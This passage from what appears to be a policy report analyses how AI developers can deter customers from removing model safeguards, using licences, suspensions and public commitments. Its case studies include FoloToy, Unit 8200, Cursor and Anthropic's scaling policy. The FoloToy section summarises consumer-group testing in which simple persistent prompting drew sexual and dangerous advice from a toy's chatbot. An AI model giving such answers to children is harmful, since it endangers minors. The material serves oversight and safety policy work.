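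Ending zero retention is a useful step between a warning and a suspension because it lets the developer see more of the customer's activity without interrupting service. A garden retailer would barely notice, but a bank whose regulators forbid it to let outsiders hold its records might have to stop using the model, which could be as damaging as termination.

### Open weights and their licences

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these powers. It can still attach a licence to the model and decide what to release next. The deployer would keep the model it already has, so its loss L in the deterrence condition includes only possible legal costs, bad publicity and whatever it would lose by missing later versions.

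Some licences for open models forbid particular uses. Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, bars various uses, including military ones. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) also restrict use, and they require anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to impose the same restrictions on the next user. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, adopted one in 2022.

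These rules work only if people follow them voluntarily or a court enforces them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that many would probably fail in court. A licence normally works because a copyright owner can decide who copies the work and on what conditions, but Henderson and Lemley think developers probably have no copyright in a model's weights. If so, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy the weights, and withdrawing that permission changes nothing.

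A developer might then sue for breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley see two obstacles. Copyright law increasingly overrides contracts that try to restrict copying in ways copyright doesn't, and in many cases the person who misused the model never made a valid contract with its developer. Someone who got Llama from a friend, for example, may never have agreed to Meta's terms. They add that competition law and the doctrine of copyright misuse may invalidate anticompetitive terms. Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unlawful, and developers to rely more on technical measures than on doubtful contracts.

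In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Contractor and colleagues argued that licences restricting use could give legal force to ethical guidelines that otherwise depend on goodwill. This argument has some merit even if Henderson and Lemley are right about most users. A company that accepted Meta's terms before downloading Llama is easier to sue than someone who got a copy from a third party. Large companies also tend to obey licences of doubtful validity, because their lawyers want to avoid testing them in court. But companies this cautious are also less likely to remove a model's safeguards, so the licence has the most influence over users the developer has little need to deter.

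The legal weakness matters much less for hosted models, because the developer doesn't need a court's help to stop serving a customer. The contract mainly protects the developer if the customer sues over the interruption. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's commercial terms free it from liability for profits or data that a customer loses through a suspension. The publisher of an open model has to find the user and go to court before it can stop anything.

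In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute under the People's Liberation Army, had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. The evidence came from the researchers' own academic papers, which described a research project and didn't show that the army was using the tool. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. But Meta had no account to close, and suing Chinese military researchers probably wouldn't have made them delete anything.

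Refusing such a user future models is also hard, because a developer can't publish the next model's weights for everyone except one institute. It would have to stop publishing the weights and offer the model through an interface or to vetted users, which would also end open access for the many people who had kept to the licence.

The developer's best chance to prevent this comes before release. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) recommend that developers take particular care with any form of access they can't later take back. Where the evidence on risk is unclear, they suggest first offering the model through a secure, closely monitored interface for a sustained period to see how people use it. The developer could still withdraw the model if the results were bad, but the trial would only show how people use it while its safeguards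 are in place.

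## What happened when developers did cut off a customer?

Meta had no account to close when Chinese military researchers adapted its model. Companies that control access can cut a customer off, and in several public disputes they have done so or announced that they would. None of these disputes is a clear case of a deployer losing access for removing a safeguard. FoloToy, a toymaker, put too few safeguards around a model. Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, reportedly used Microsoft's services for a forbidden purpose. The disputes over the coding companies Windsurf and Cursor arose because of who was buying them. The table compares the three cases with the fullest public record.

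| | FoloToy | Unit 8200 | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer did | Sold a talking toy with poor safeguards | Reportedly stored phone calls from mass surveillance | Came under a new owner, SpaceX |
| Unsafe modification? | Possibly | No, a forbidden use | No |
| Who found out | A consumer group | Journalists | The sale was public |
| How fast the supplier acted | Within a day | After 50 days | Gave notice after two weeks, for a cutoff 76 days later |
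| What the customer did next | Stopped sales, reviewed its safeguards, resumed sales | Unknown | Its owner negotiated a new agreement |
| Did access return? | Apparently, within about two weeks | Microsoft gave no date for it | The cutoff never took full effect |
| Did behaviour improve? | Yes, but not completely | Unknown | OpenAI accused Cursor itself of nothing |

### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sells Kumma, a teddy bear that talks to children through a chatbot. Customers choose the chatbot's model on a web portal, and in autumn 2025 the default was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the bear for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), its yearly report on dangerous toys.

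With GPT-4o, Kumma gave tips on kissing and, after persistent but simple prompting, explained sexual fetishes in detail. With a model from the French company Mistral, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches. CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that a child is unlikely to mention kinks to a teddy bear or ask the follow-up questions an adult would. But they were surprised that the bear kept bringing up new explicit subjects unprompted.

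PIRG published the report on 13 November 2025, and the next day OpenAI told the group that it had suspended FoloToy. OpenAI treated the case as a breach of its usage policy. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reports that the company cited its ban on any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises minors.

It is unclear whether FoloToy had also made an unsafe modification. A toymaker has to add instructions and filters to make a chatbot designed for adults suitable for small children. The ones FoloToy used were evidently poor, but there is no evidence that it had removed better ones. The danger was still similar to that of a missing filter, because any child who owned the bear might come across it.

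FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* that FoloToy then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit. FoloToy resumed sales on 24 November, after what it described as a full week of review and testing. It said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system.

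The loss of OpenAI's models probably didn't force FoloToy to stop selling. Its portal also offered Mistral's model, so it could have run the bears on that model instead. But PIRG had obtained bad answers from that model too, and parents were about to do their Christmas shopping. Bad publicity explains the halt at least as well as the suspension does.

Reports differ on what powered the bear afterwards. According to AFP, FoloToy's website said that Kumma now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the portal's options included two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 in the week sales resumed. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI would confirm that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Both reports could be accurate, since the portal offers several models and FoloToy may have changed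 the list more than once.

On either account, FoloToy's loss L was small, because it either found a substitute within days or regained OpenAI's models in about two weeks. A toymaker watching this would have learned that OpenAI acts quickly once a scandal breaks, and that a suspension is fairly easy to survive.

The toy did get safer. When PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. A year later PIRG tested seven AI toys, apparently including Kumma, which ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* lists among those that had improved. But all seven told testers where to find dangerous things in the home, such as knives, matches and bleach, according to Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*,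 a Vietnamese report on the same tests.

It is unclear how much the suspension contributed to this improvement. Landymore suspects that FoloToy's overhaul was largely a switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. If so, the bear became safer because OpenAI supplied a better model, and a longer ban would have delayed the improvement. PIRG's criticism may also have been enough without a suspension. The Miko 3, a toy robot that PIRG also tested in 2025, improved over the same year. It stopped being clingy when a child wanted to leave, and parents can now turn off its chatbot.

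OpenAI's action doesn't seem to have deterred other toy makers much. In the 2026 tests, two toys marketed to children as young as three, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, eventually produced sexually explicit conversation. The Bunny had also done so the year before. Their makers may not have used OpenAI's models, in which case OpenAI had no access to withdraw.

Toymakers could still lose their retailers. After PIRG shared its 2026 findings, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the flagged toys from their websites, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. For a toymaker in the weeks before Christmas, losing Amazon is probably worse than losing a chatbot it can replace in days. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's reports, wants AI companies to vet the firms that put their models into toys, which would catch poor safeguards before a child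 owns the toy.

OpenAI also had little to lose by suspending FoloToy. A few months earlier, it had announced a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers. Landymore asked whether OpenAI would cut off Mattel if a Mattel toy failed in the same way, and the suspension of one small firm is weak evidence that it would.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft withdrew services from a large and powerful customer in September 2025, though it took much longer to act. It was acting mainly as a cloud company in a dispute over how the customer used its services, and nobody alleged that the customer had altered a model.

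On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported in a joint investigation that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was collecting Palestinian civilians' phone calls and storing them on Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft disables cloud services for Israeli intel unit citing surveillance misuse* reports that sources inside the unit said the system could process up to a million calls an hour, and that the military used the recordings to plan operations. Internal documents projected that the arrangement would earn Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

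Nine days after the article, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and confirmed that its standard terms forbid this kind of use. On 25 September it told Israel's defence ministry that it was disabling some of the ministry's subscriptions. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the decision in a published message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The disabled services included some cloud storage and AI services used by one unit, though Smith didn't list them. He stressed that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

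Microsoft's privacy commitments limited what it could find out. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the content the ministry had stored. They found that the ministry had used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its promises to customers. In the deterrence condition, d was close to zero until sources talked to the Guardian.

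Once the story was out, Microsoft had strong reasons to act. It had claimed for more than two decades that it doesn't help anyone carry out mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the issue. A customer whose misconduct stayed out of the press would have faced a much lower risk of losing access.

Smith didn't say what happened to the recordings. The newspaper article warned the customer that Microsoft might investigate, and Microsoft's decision came seven weeks later, so the customer had time to copy its files elsewhere. A customer that loses cloud storage can usually move its data to another provider and carry on, whereas a deployer that loses access to a hosted model can't take the model with it. Microsoft could stop its own services from supporting the surveillance, but it couldn't ensure that the surveillance ended.

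Microsoft disabled only specific subscriptions, which avoided interrupting unrelated work, including protecting other systems against hackers. But such a limited cutoff is a weak deterrent, much like withdrawing a single fine-tuned model.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Developers have also withdrawn access, or threatened to, when a competitor was about to buy a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic blocked the coding company Windsurf from its Claude models after news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. The purchase later fell through. Windsurf hadn't made a model unsafe or used one for a forbidden purpose.

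Cursor, another popular coding tool, lets programmers choose among models from several developers. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy the firm behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, according to the Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

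OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives the company's reasons. OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also felt more responsible than before for how customers would use Astra, its forthcoming model. The contract let OpenAI cancel only for a limited time after the acquisition, so it had to decide before it could see how Cursor behaved under SpaceX.

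OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed and kept supplying its existing models during that time, but refused to supply new ones. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cutoff by opening their own OpenAI accounts. The notice period and this option protected Cursor's users, who had done nothing wrong. Cursor itself risked losing customers, because competing tools would have OpenAI's newest models and it would not.

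When the deadline arrived on 12 November, OpenAI extended it without setting a new date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain the newest ones, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible.

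This could mean that the threat worked, since OpenAI wanted assurances from an owner it distrusted and got new protections after threatening to leave. It could also mean that OpenAI gave in. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the company never explained its change of mind and published almost nothing about the new safeguards. Clubic also repeats guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed these motives. The two companies also kept the financial terms secret, so an outsider can't tell which conceded more.

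The protections may not have much to do with safety either. Restrictions on a model's outputs are often meant to keep competitors from training on them, and SpaceX makes competing models. OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor. The research firm IDC, in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), treated the announced cutoff as a competitive move that would strengthen Codex.

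Both episodes show that developers are willing to lose business from a well-known customer when they have a strong enough reason. Anthropic did so, and OpenAI withheld new models from Cursor while the two sides negotiated. But when the customer belongs to a rival, carrying out the threat also serves the developer's own interests. When an ordinary customer weakens a filter, enforcing the rule usually costs the developer money and brings no competitive benefit. A high c in a commercial dispute therefore doesn't imply a high c in a safety dispute.

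Cutting off customers for commercial reasons can also weaken the threat to cut them off for unsafe modifications. As with mistaken suspensions, a customer that may lose access whatever it does has less reason to keep its filters in place. Commercial withdrawals give all of a developer's customers, including those it may later need to deter, a reason to keep a second model ready. In the earlier invented example, a backup would lower the garden-supply chain's expected loss from €0.6m to €0.44m if it made an unsafe modification.

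Customers may also stop believing the stated reason. OpenAI mentioned trust, contract terms and the responsibility that comes with a powerful model in its notice to Cursor, but IDC still analysed the move as competitive. If deployers generally read such announcements this way, they will learn to be careful about who acquires them but may not learn much about which safeguards to keep. A developer could reduce this confusion by saying when a cutoff is commercial and naming the broken rule when it is about safety.

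### What the public cases can show

A handful of disputes can show that suppliers are able to withdraw access and sometimes do, but not how often the threat deters deployers. When a deployer considers removing a filter and decides against it, there is no incident to report.

The press could report the same number of cases whether or not the threat deters deployers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 deployers consider an unsafe modification, the threat stops 900 of them, and the press reports on two of the 100 who go ahead. If only 100 deployers had considered it and the threat had stopped none of them, the same 100 cases could have led to the same two reports. A rise in public suspensions would also be ambiguous, since it could come from worse behaviour or from better detection.

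Breaches settled privately are also missing from the public record. A developer that notices a loosened filter can write to the customer, who can restore it the same afternoon, and neither has much reason to announce it. Outsiders exposed both FoloToy and Unit 8200, but developers may find more breaches themselves than the public record shows.

Reporters also choose the cases that make good stories, such as a teddy bear that discusses bondage, an army's surveillance system and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses. They are unlikely to cover a garden retailer that stopped keeping records of its conversations, even if thousands of businesses have done the same.

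OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules apply to every developer using its interface and that it monitors and enforces them, but it gave no numbers with that statement. Useful figures would show how many organisations a developer warned, restricted and suspended, the reason for each action, and whether the organisation fixed the problem. Totals of banned accounts can't replace these figures, because they mix companies with individual users and one company may hold many accounts. If most organisations restored their safeguards after a warning, that would be fairly good evidence that the possibility of losing access influences deployers that have already broken a rule.

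It still wouldn't show how many others the threat had stopped beforehand. Finding that out would require testing products whether or not anyone had complained about them, as PIRG does with toys. Testing products that use the same developer's models before and after a well-known suspension would give some idea of whether other deployers had become more careful. The tests would also need a comparison group, since newer models might have made all the products safer anyway.

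## Why might a developer not carry out the threat, and what could bind it?

A developer that cuts off a deployer for breaking the rules usually loses a paying customer. Suppose the developer discovers that the garden-supply chain has switched off its filter on dangerous chemicals. If the chain expects the developer to do nothing in order to keep the income, then c, the chance that the developer acts on what it finds, is low, and better monitoring won't help much.

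### The decision after a violation

Game theorists judge whether a threat is credible by starting at the end. They work out what the developer will want to do once it has discovered a violation, and assume that the deployer can foresee this. By then the threat has failed to prevent the violation, so the developer gains nothing just from keeping its word. It withdraws access only if

R > M + K

R is the developer's benefit from withdrawal, mainly the lawsuits and bad publicity it avoids. M is the margin the developer loses, which is what the deployer pays minus the cost of serving the deployer. K is the cost to the developer if the deployer sues, complains in public or moves its other business elsewhere.

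The numbers here are also invented. Dropping the chain would spare the developer an expected €0.8m in claims and bad publicity, but it would cost the developer €1.2m in lost margin and an expected €0.5m in legal costs and retaliation. Since R (€0.8m) is less than M + K (€1.7m), the developer keeps its customer. The chain can work this out before it changes the filter, so it has little reason to worry about the warning, even if the developer meant it when it signed the contract.

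R is often much smaller than the harm that withdrawal would prevent, since most of that harm falls on other people. If a visitor to the chain's website learns how to poison a neighbour's dog, the neighbour bears the loss, and the developer suffers only if somebody traces the advice to its model. But M can also be smaller than it looks, because a developer with more demand than computing power can sell the computing power the chain was using to another customer within days.

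Careful contracts can reduce K. A developer takes a legal risk, O'Brien and colleagues warn, if its contracts don't clearly allow it to restrict or withdraw a model. They recommend writing these steps into the terms. Contracts that promise a minimum amount of uptime should also make exceptions for emergencies, so that the developer doesn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. But even if contracts reduced K to zero, the developer in the example would give up €1.2m to gain €0.8m.

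The developer would be better off if it could commit in advance to withdrawing access, even though it won't want to do so later. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen their bargaining position by giving up the freedom to back down. For instance, a negotiator can stake their reputation on a promise or send an agent who can't change their instructions. This works only if the other side knows about the commitment and believes it would be hard to undo.

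### What other customers learn

Reputation is the easiest commitment for developers to make. Suppose the developer has twenty other customers who might loosen their own filters, and making each of them more careful is worth €0.1m to it. Withdrawing access from the chain is then worth another €2m, which raises R to €2.8m, so the developer carries out the threat.

But at least ten of the other customers have to find out, because with nine the developer only breaks even. If it settles the matter confidentially, it gets none of the €2m, and keeping the chain pays better, as in the original calculation.

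Economists have argued about whether this kind of reputation makes sense. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Reinhard Selten imagined a retailer with shops in twenty towns and one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. If one does, the retailer can either start a price war, which hurts both sides, or share the market. In the last town, the retailer has no later competitors to deter, so it shares. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't influence what happens in the twentieth, so the retailer shares in the nineteenth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten couldn't fault the logic, but he said that in the retailer's place he would fight the early competitors anyway.

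David Kreps and Robert Wilson explained why he might be right in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). Suppose customers think there is a small chance that the developer enforces its rules whatever the cost, perhaps because its founders care more about safety than profit. A developer that cares only about money then has a reason to act like a strict one, because customers will learn that it isn't strict the first time it lets a violation pass. Suppose also that ten customers decide in turn whether to break the rules, and each will break them unless it thinks punishment is at least 50% likely. In Kreps and Wilson's basic model, the first customer will be deterred if it initially thinks there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the developer is strict.

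That result assumes that each customer deterred is worth more to the developer than one punishment costs it. In the invented example, withdrawal costs the developer a net €0.9m and each customer it influences is worth only €0.1m, so a single withdrawal must influence many customers. The effect also weakens as a developer gets closer to running out of money or selling itself to a competitor, because it then has little use for a good reputation next year.

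Neither side usually wants publicity. The deployer doesn't want its customers to know that it removed a safeguard, and the developer doesn't want to look like a supplier that exposes its clients. A developer could publish short notices without names, such as "A retailer lost access for 60 days after disabling a filter." Other customers would then know what to expect, which would keep K low. But outsiders can't check an anonymous notice, so a lenient developer could publish only the cases that make it look strict. An auditor with access to the full records would have to confirm that the notices were complete.

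### Large customers

A larger customer brings in more margin, and reputation may no longer make up for losing it. If the chain paid ten times as much, M would be €12m. R might also rise, because a bigger customer's product reaches more people, but it would have to rise more than fourfold to offset the lost margin, even with all twenty other customers watching. The table keeps the direct part of R at €0.8m except where noted.

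| Case | R | M + K | Does the developer act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else learns of the withdrawal | €0.8m | €1.7m | No |
| Five other customers learn of it | €1.3m | €1.7m | No |
| All twenty learn of it | €2.8m | €1.7m | Yes |
| All twenty learn of it, but the customer pays ten times as much | €2.8m | €12.5m | No |
| The developer only adds its own filter, and nobody learns of it | €0.6m | €0.2m | Yes |

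The best-known example of weak resolve involves Microsoft, a very large partner that had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and licensed its models. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board to review new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Roose (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

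Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, its spokesman confirmed that Bing had run a small trial with an early version of what became GPT-4. He added that the safety board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand, though approval came later. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the company's safety record to Roose in general terms and didn't mention the test.

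Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which relays a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. It also quotes the researcher Jacob Hilton, who said the incident was "kind of completely ignored." According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, OpenAI's chief executive didn't tell his board about the test, so some people who might have objected didn't know about it.

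Microsoft had skipped a review, and nobody alleged that it had removed a safeguard. OpenAI's mild response also has a more innocent explanation than fear of its partner. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports the court testimony of Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's safety preparations. She said the model itself posed no huge risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful. On her account, R was small apart from the value of the precedent. The companies approved the test afterwards, which set the precedent that skipping the review had no consequences.

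OpenAI would also have had trouble carrying out a threat. A few teams at Microsoft had access to OpenAI's code and model weights, according to Lokmat Times, so OpenAI may not have been able to switch the model off on its own. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead.

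### Smaller steps and delegated decisions

A developer that won't terminate a large contract may still be willing to take a smaller step. The chain removed its own filter, but the developer can filter the model's answers before they reach the chain. In the last row of the table, this stops most of the dangerous answers and costs the developer only €0.2m in complaints and lost use. The developer would do this even if nobody else heard of it. The chain's customers would get much the same refusals as before, so the chain would gain little from having removed its filter except the saved wages of the staff who used to monitor conversations.

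O'Brien and colleagues designed their deployment corrections mainly for models that prove dangerous after release, but many of them would also work against a single deployer. The developer can cap the number of people who use an application, limit how much text the model handles at once, or stop the model from setting itself new tasks. O'Brien and colleagues recommend requiring little evidence for gentle steps and much more for drastic ones. This would raise c for gentle steps, because a mistake would be easy to correct.

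Schelling saw another advantage in dividing a large threat into smaller ones. The party making the threat can carry out the first few with little harm to itself, which gives the other side more reason to believe in the rest. But if a developer has issued five warnings and never gone further, its customers will learn to treat a warning as the whole punishment. A deadline helps prevent this. The developer could announce that a rate limit will begin after two weeks, and a suspension after six, unless the deployer shows that it has restored the filter. Each penalty would then take effect unless somebody at the developer intervened to stop it.

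The person deciding whether to withdraw access is likely to work in sales, which is a reason to give the decision to people with no revenue targets. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to settle in advance who may restrict a model. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, the head of the security team shuts down a misbehaving model while the chief executive is asleep, because the written plan allows it. They also describe Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop it. Amazon adapted the idea for its customer service staff, who can remove a defective product from sale.

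Delegation of this kind should work for emergencies, but it is less reliable when the decision keeps costing the company money after senior staff have had time to reconsider it. A body with formal authority can lose it, as OpenAI's own board did. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and TechCrunch lists the India test among the warning signs that led to this. When employees sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore him, the board reversed its decision, and the members who had opposed him stepped down. If a security analyst suspended the company's largest customer, executives could easily restore the account within days.

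### Rivals who would take the business

If a competitor will serve the chain the next day, a developer that withdraws access gives up its profit to a company it is trying to beat, and the unsafe assistant soon reappears on the competitor's model. The developer may still avoid lawsuits, but it can't justify the lost profit by saying that anyone is safer. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to discourage careful companies from restricting their models, because they would bear the cost while less careful companies gained their customers.

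Developers could agree to turn away one another's banned customers, though competition law limits such agreements. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sharing the cost instead. Shipowners have long used mutual insurance clubs to cover losses too large for any one owner to bear, and AI developers could set up a similar fund to compensate a member that has to withdraw a model. In the example, a fund that replaced three quarters of the €1.2m margin would reduce M to €0.3m. M + K would then equal R, at €0.8m, and the developer would carry out the threat if even one other customer took notice.

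O'Brien and colleagues considered a developer that withdraws a whole model, and they admit that the fund would need rules against free riders. A fund that also covered withdrawing access from single customers would need stricter rules, because a developer could cut off a customer over a price dispute, say it did so for safety and claim the money. The fund would have to investigate each case, and competitors would have to show one another evidence about their customers. Such an arrangement is hard to imagine for a customer like an ordinary garden retailer, but it might be worth the trouble for a few very large contracts.

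### A public promise and its withdrawal

A developer can also bind itself by promising publicly, so that breaking the promise would be embarrassing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-documented test of how long such a promise lasts. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic sorted future models into capability levels and set out the safeguards each level would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

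Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The pledge concerned Anthropic's own models, not its customers, and keeping it could have stopped much of the company's work. Dropping one deployer would lose Anthropic only that deployer's business, so the change is weak evidence of whether it would enforce its usage policy. But the change does show that a company can abandon a conditional promise that would be damaging to keep when it has the power to rewrite it.

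Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The levels were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the highest levels by itself. According to a RAND report Anthropic cited, nobody can currently meet the strictest standard for protecting model weights.

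The other reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The chief executive and the board approved the change unanimously. Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only in narrower circumstances. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns about slowing down alone.

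Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers didn't make similar commitments, but he accepts that the company let people believe it was more firmly bound. He mainly argues that rigid commitments about a fast-moving technology are hard to get right. A company that guessed wrong may have to spend its effort on measures that do little for safety, and staff who find a rule unreasonable will tend to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

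Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that the old policy led to somewhat stronger safeguards, but complains that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He thinks the company has more or less given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

Karnofsky's case is fairly strong when applied to a pledge to stop building models, since nobody in 2023 could have known what the models or the competition would look like in 2026. It is weaker when applied to rules for customers, because a developer can say quite precisely that a retailer must keep a certain filter running, and can enforce that rule without falling behind its competitors in research.

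One of his warnings does apply here. He felt that the old policy put a distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments, because finding that a model had reached the next level would have had drastic consequences. A rule that forces a developer to terminate every confirmed violator could have the same effect. The developer's investigators would know that a finding against a big customer meant losing the contract, so they might look less carefully. In the earlier example, d was 0.5 and c was 0.4. If the rule raised c to 1 but the reluctance to look reduced d to 0.2, d × c would still be 0.2, and the threat would deter the chain no more than before.

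Karnofsky also gives some evidence that a promise can work even if it can be broken. Anthropic's old policy required strong protection against people who trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate to provide it, and somebody had to deal with customers who complained about false alarms or asked for exemptions. Cloud partners had to run the same filters as Anthropic. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have managed this without the policy, because the written goal gave the people responsible for safety a reason to insist. That is the judgement of someone who worked on it, but it seems plausible. A written rule on customers who remove safeguards might help in a similar way.

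### Rules for customers

Developers' safety frameworks cover testing models in much more detail than punishing customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on recommendations for the industry, plans for future safeguards, risk reports and the company's own governance, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors, but no section on customers that break the rules. Those rules are in the usage policy, where Anthropic says what it "may" do to a violator. That wording commits the company to very little, because it can be lenient without breaking its word.

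In 2024, Kembery and Reed proposed that developers publish the conditions under which they will grant and withdraw each kind of access, in terms clear enough for outside watchdogs to notice when a developer breaks its own rules. They thought developers' decisions about access were improvised and opaque, and noted that OpenAI's framework at the time reserved dangerous models for trusted parties without defining who counted as one. They expected published conditions to make developers more likely to follow their own rules, and to help businesses that need to know what access they can count on. They also saw a risk that a policy that exists mainly on paper would reduce support for legislation without making anyone safer.

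Published triggers would help most where a violation is easy to define. "The customer has turned off the agreed filter" is a good trigger because two honest people would usually agree on whether it had happened. "The customer has made the model more dangerous" would have the same problem as Anthropic's capability levels. Even with a precise list, a deployer can look for a harmful change that isn't on it, so a developer would probably need both a fixed penalty for the listed changes and discretion over the rest.

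### When the facts are in dispute

Many violations won't be clear at first. The developer's classifier may have flagged twenty questions about slug bait, and the chain may answer that they came from a vet writing a leaflet. If the developer is only 60% sure that the chain has done anything wrong, the expected benefit of cutting it off falls from €0.8m to €0.48m, and K rises because the chain is more likely to win in court.

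Notice and a right of appeal partly solve this problem. The developer tells the chain which rule it seems to have broken and gives it a few days to explain or fix the fault. Innocent customers can then clear themselves, which means fewer mistaken withdrawals and so a stronger threat against guilty customers. But a guilty customer can use the time to restore the filter for the inspection, then remove it again. For dangerous changes, the developer should restrict the service immediately and hear the appeal later.

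The body that hears the appeal could be modeled on those that oversee vaccine trials. When a volunteer falls ill, the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its recommendation. O'Brien and colleagues use this example to show how companies can share authority over a shutdown, but note that the process can be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its COVID-19 trials.

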